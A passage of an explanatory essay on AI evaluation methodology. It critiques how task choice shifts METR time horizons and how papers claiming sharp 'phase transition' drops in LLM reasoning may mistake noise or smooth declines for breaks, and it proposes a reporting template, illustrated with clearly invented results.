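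Outside software, task length sometimes predicts very little about whether models succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships between how long tasks take people and how often models succeed, both on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant work. A model's time horizon on software tasks also would not have predicted one result in METR's November update. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

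Even within software, the choice of tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because this removes a few machine-learning problems on which it scored highly. METR's confidence intervals account for random variation in which tasks are chosen, but not for systematic differences between the suite and real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the human testers as a small, biased sample of METR's peers.

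The human times also leave out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for random error in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data support estimates of the rate of progress on its tasks much better than estimates of any one model's exact horizon.

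## Testing and reporting a sharp drop

Mixing tasks of different difficulty can hide a sharp drop, but researchers can also mistake a smooth decline for a sharp one. Two papers from 2026 report phase-transition behaviour in language models, and both give enough detail to partly check the claim.

### Logic problems in nine bins

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, gave 16 models sets of premises and asked whether a further statement was true, false or uncertain. Each problem's complexity score is the square root of a weighted count of its logical operators and proof steps. An "and" counts 1, a "not" 2, an "if–then" 3, an exclusive "or" 3.5 and each proof step 2. The researchers sorted the problems into nine bins by score and ran the models at temperature zero.

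They report that accuracy stays fairly stable and then collapses within one or two "critical intervals" per model, which they compare to water freezing. These are three of the models:

| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95% | 91% | 87% | 83% | 70% | 70% | 59% | 54% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 85% | 75% | 60% | 54% | 37% | 39% | 37% | 33% |
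| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 95% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 70% | 46% | 32% | 34% |

The paper doesn't state how many problems each bin holds. The test set has 1,500, so an average bin would hold about 167. The first bin is probably smaller, because 11 of the 16 accuracies reported for it are multiples of 1/60. If two neighbouring bins each held 167 problems and accuracy was near 50%, the difference in accuracy between them would have a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce differences of up to about 11 points in 95% of comparisons.

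Chance affects the largest of several measured steps more than it affects a step chosen in advance. If GPT-4.1 Mini's true accuracy fell by the same 6.4 points from each bin to the next, chance would still make some measured steps larger than others, and the largest of the eight would average about 13 points. The model's largest measured step was 12.5 points, which is consistent with an even decline.

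The paper gives no numerical rule for identifying a critical interval. It reports such an interval for Gemma3-1B, whose accuracy starts at 55% and never falls by more than 9 points between neighbouring bins. If the first bin has 60 problems, a 9-point fall is only 1.2 standard errors. Qwen3-14B is the best candidate for a real break, because chance can't plausibly explain its 25-point fall between the sixth and seventh bins. But a smooth S-shaped curve also falls fastest in the middle, and only narrower bins could show whether Qwen3-14B's accuracy drops abruptly.

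The researchers tuned the complexity score to track accuracy, choosing the operator weights and the square root that gave the strongest correlation between the two on a separate set of problems. So we would expect accuracy to fall as the score rises, though tuning alone wouldn't create a sharp drop.

Taking the square root makes a decline among the hardest problems look steeper than it would on the weighted count itself, because each step in the score covers more of the count at the high end. Going from a score of 5 to 6 adds 11 points to the count, while going from 9 to 10 adds 19. The two scales fit the data almost equally well, with a correlation of −0.399 with the square root and −0.391 without it. Either way, the score explains only about 16% of the variation in which answers were right.

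One of the paper's own checks suggests a gradual decline in accuracy. Among problems with 14 to 17 premises, accuracy fell from 78% to 67%, 62% and then 50% across four increasing levels of complexity.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the transitions are intrinsic to the models, because step-by-step prompting and further training raised accuracy without moving the steep part of the curve. But raising the curve does move the point where it crosses any fixed accuracy level. For example, step-by-step prompting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on problems of medium complexity from 49.8% to 58.4%, so its 50% boundary moved towards harder problems.

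### The point of steepest decline

The other paper, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen Plus on nine puzzles at five or more levels of difficulty. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, 3-SAT, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and a program checked every solution.

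GPT-5 Pro did best, getting about 80% of outcomes correct across all puzzles and levels. On 3-SAT it succeeded up to level 6, while most of the other models failed from level 3 on. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at level 4. Nearly every model failed Sudoku at every level. Averaged over models and puzzles, success fell most between levels 3 and 4.

The study defines a model's collapse threshold as the level at which accuracy falls most steeply. Every falling curve has a steepest point unless it is perfectly straight, and even then noise in the measurements will create one. The location of that point also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. In the constant-error model, with L moves and a success rate of s per move, accuracy is sᴸ. Its slope per extra disk is proportional to Lsᴸ, because each disk doubles L. The slope is steepest when L =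 −1/ln s, where accuracy is 1/e, or 37%. If the model gets 99.9% of moves right, this happens at 10 disks. When the same accuracy is plotted against the number of moves, the curve is steepest at the first move.

The threshold is harder to interpret because the researchers aligned the levels across puzzles by judgment. They described level 3, for example, as "intermediate complexity", so the distance from level 3 to level 4 has no fixed meaning. Such judgments can be poor guides to how difficult a problem is for models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how difficult the questions were for 22 models.

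The study doesn't report the number of runs per cell, and its summary map shows only one outcome for each. With one run per cell, a gradual decline can look abrupt. If the true success rates at five levels were 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, one run at each level would produce a single switch from success to failure 57% of the time.

The study's central hypothesis is that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually, while pattern matching should fail abruptly. This conflicts with its own constant-error formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which it describes as "leading to sharp collapse". Under that formula, a model that follows the right procedure with rare slips would also fail abruptly. Pattern matching can also fail gradually. A model that had memorised solutions to 90% of small problems, 60% of medium ones and 30% of large ones would decline smoothly without reasoning.

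The paper's discussion more cautiously notes that the results don't show that models stop reasoning on hard problems. It recommends using finer levels and formally estimating where a curve breaks.

### Telling a break from a steep curve

The simplest test is to measure more sizes within the drop. If a model solves 95% of puzzles with 8 disks and 5% with 16, its success rate could fall suddenly at one size or gradually over the whole range. Testing 9 to 15 disks would show which. If the drop falls between two consecutive sizes, the experimenter needs a finer parameter. For example, Raju and Netrapalli kept the puzzle at 10 disks, asked for only the first c moves, and varied c.

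The experimenter can then fit a smooth curve and a broken curve to some of the cells and see which better predicts the others. The smooth curve could be logistic, with an allowance for guessing. The broken curve has one success rate up to a certain problem size and a lower rate beyond it. Testing on held-out cells matters because the experimenter can place the break at the largest step in the fitted data, even if that step arose by chance.

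If a held-out cell has c successes in n runs, a curve that predicts a success rate of p scores

c ln p + (n − c) ln(1 − p).

The curve with the higher total predicts better. Suppose the smooth curve predicts 60% on 9 disks, the broken curve predicts 90%, and the model succeeds in 62 of 100 runs. The smooth curve scores −66.5 and the broken curve scores −94.0. The difference of 27.5 means that the result was nearly a trillion times as probable under the smooth curve. Cells far from the drop are much less useful, because both curves predict almost the same success rate there.

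No experiment can prove that a success rate jumps, because a steep enough smooth curve could fit the same data. The data can only put an upper limit on the width of the transition. Others can test the claim that "success falls from 90% to 10% within one disk", but "success collapses" is too vague to test.

To claim a phase transition in the strict sense, an experimenter needs to vary a second size parameter and show that the drop keeps narrowing as problems grow. In path-finding, for example, they could measure how success falls with lookahead at 2, 4, 8 and 16 branches. With a constant error rate, success always falls from 90% to 10% over a 21.9-fold rise in steps, so a constant rate could not explain a drop that kept narrowing as branches were added. Problems with different correct answers also need separate scores, as with 3-SAT.

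Changing the scoring or the test conditions helps to identify the cause of a sharp drop. In the Tower of Hanoi, the most informative partial score is the model's accuracy on moves for which every earlier move was correct. If this accuracy stays steady as the puzzle grows, that would suggest the drop comes from accumulating errors, whereas a sudden fall at one size would suggest a change in how the model approaches the puzzle.

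Testing with a larger token budget can show that a sharp drop comes from the token limit rather than from reasoning. At 10 tokens per move, a 9-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 5,100 tokens and a 10-disk solution about 10,200. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would fall from 60% success on 9 disks to 0% on 10. Without the limit, it would fall to 36%. If the drop moves when the budget grows or when the model may run code, it depends on those conditions, but it still matters to anyone who uses the model under them.

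The experimenter should count truncated answers, refusals, badly formatted answers and wrong answers separately at every size. The nine-puzzle study partly does this by separating wrong solutions from "collapses", outputs that were incomplete or that the checking program could not read. Collapses made up nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's outcomes. But the researchers set the token budget high enough to avoid truncation at the lower levels and did not raise it for harder ones, so some of the collapses at high levels may be truncations.

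### What happens to truncated runs

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026), a benchmark, reports its uncertainty better than either paper. It tested 16 open models on chains of rules such as "if A then B, if B then C", asking whether the last item was true. Chain lengths doubled from 1 to 128 steps. At each length, every model answered the same 20 different chains, once each, at temperature zero.

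The paper gives a 95% Wilson interval for each accuracy it plots or tabulates. Most models were at or near 100% even at 128 steps. The lowest score was 70% (interval 48% to 86%), from a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

The paper defines a breaking point as the shortest length at which measured accuracy falls below 95%. With 20 problems per length, two errors are enough to produce one. A model with a true success rate of 98% at every length would appear to have a breaking point about 39% of the time. Testing of most models stopped at the breaking point, so their accuracy at longer lengths was not measured.

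Islam and colleagues exclude truncated runs from the benchmark's results instead of counting them as wrong, to avoid confusing the limits of their hardware with the limits of the models. They report how many runs they excluded so that readers can judge the effect. The effect is small for gpt-oss-20b, which solved all 18 of the 128-step chains it completed and ran out of space on two others. Its success rate on the 20 chains would have been 90% if both truncated runs had failed and 100% if both had succeeded.

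Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a smaller context window (the total text it can process) and completed only three of the 20 chains. It got all three right, so the paper lists it as unbroken at 128 steps. Three successes in three runs give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%, which is valid only if the completed runs are typical. If all 17 truncated runs had failed, its success rate would be 15%.

A model tends to write more when it is struggling, so completed runs often aren't typical. In Zhang and colleagues' logic problems, accuracy was 95% for the shortest answers and about 40% for answers of more than 180 tokens. Excluding truncated runs therefore usually makes a model look too good, and because this effect grows with problem size, it can hide a real drop. Counting truncated runs as wrong has the opposite effect and can create a drop that a larger token budget would remove.

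Someone who will use the model with the same budget should count truncated runs as failures, but someone who wants to know what it could do with more space should rerun them with a larger budget. In something close to such a rerun, a version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus with a window four times as large solved 95% of the benchmark's 128-step chains. Setting the truncated runs aside therefore gave roughly the right answer in this case.

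Even a well-reported result can mislead if the test's correct answers are unbalanced. The correct answer to every chain question was "True". In another part of the benchmark, a premise contradicted a step of the chain, and the correct answer was always "Indeterminate". All seven models tuned to give short, direct answers scored 100% on the 128-step chains and between 0% and 0.3% on the contradictions. A program that always printed "True" would score 100% on the chains and 0% on the contradictions. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for one answer could explain such a result and that balanced answers are needed to rule this out.

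### A reporting template

A report on a sharp drop should let a reader repeat the test and judge how precisely it locates the boundary. This example uses invented results for lists of four-digit numbers, with the same success rates as the middle row of the map in the first section.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model A, version of 3 November 2026, through its developer's own service; tested 2–4 December 2026 |
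| Test conditions | Temperature 1; reasoning on; 8,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together; no tools; full prompt published |
| Generator | Each number drawn at random from 1,000 to 9,999; code and random seeds published |
| Range tested | 10 to 50 numbers in steps of 10, chosen before testing |
| Instances and runs | 100 new lists per cell, one run on each |
| Scoring | Exact total required; truncated runs and refusals count as failures |
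| Boundary | 50% success at 30 numbers (95% interval 28 to 32), from a logistic fit |
| Transition width | 42 numbers (95% interval 36 to 50) |
| Check on new cells | Predicted 63% at 25 numbers and 37% at 35; measured 60% and 39%, with 100 new lists each |
| Effect of truncation | If every truncated run had succeeded, boundary at 31 and width 46 |
| Conclusion | Gradual decline; no evidence of a break between 10 and 50 numbers |

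The results for each cell belong beside it:

| Numbers in the list | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 72 | 50 | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong total | 10 | 28 | 50 | 71 | 83 |
| Truncated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% Wilson interval for success | 83–94% | 63–80% | 40–60% | 19–36% | 6–17% |

The fitted curve reaches 90% at 9 numbers and 10% at 51, so both ends of the transition lie just outside the range tested. A careful experimenter would add a cell at each end before relying on the width. If the model had attempted each list several times, the report would also need to include the variance between instances and within them, and the intervals would have to account for both. If many lists had come from one template, the report would also need to include the number of templates.

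For a cell with no successes, the report should give the upper bound on the success rate, such as 11% for 0 of 25 attempts. An experimenter who tested several parameters and reports the one with the steepest drop should also list the others, because the steepest of many noisy curves tends to look sharper than it really is.

### Official guidance from 2026

In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluations should aim to measure reliability as well as accuracy. A success map with repeated runs can show both.

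In its July guidance, NAAIMES, the international network of AI institutes, asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to record each later change to the protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This is especially important for a sharp drop, because an experimenter who keeps adjusting the bins or the complexity score can produce one by chance.

NAAIMES also recommends power analysis, calculating in advance how many test items are needed to detect an effect of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 60% to 40% between two cells at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs 94 instances in each cell, each run once. A fall from 55% to 45% requires 388 per cell. With 167 problems per bin, Zhang and colleagues could reliably detect only falls of about 15 points or more.

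The NAAIMES guidance does not cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret its results, both of which matter for success maps. The template's entries for the generator, boundary and transition width therefore go beyond the guidance.

NIST's February report on statistical models, AI 800-3, is more directly useful. In it, NIST asks evaluators to disclose their statistical assumptions and to state whether their results apply only to the questions tested or also to similar ones. The report also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. When their assumptions hold, these mixed models give narrower intervals for performance on the wider population of questions than simple averages do. NIST notes that they need more assumptions than averaging but also provide ways to check some of them.

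An experimenter could adapt this method to a success map by adding the problem parameter. For an instance i of size x, the log-odds of success would be

β(m − x) + uᵢ,

where m is the midpoint, β sets the steepness and uᵢ is the instance's own deviation, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Fitting this to several runs per instance would estimate the boundary and the variation between instances together.

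The fitted β describes the curve for a typical instance. Mixing easier and harder instances makes the success surface flatter, widening its transition by a factor of roughly √(1 + 0.35σ²). For example, if σ is 2 and success on a typical instance falls from 90% to 10% over 10 disks, the cell success rate falls by the same amount over about 15 disks. A report that uses such a model therefore has to state which width it gives.
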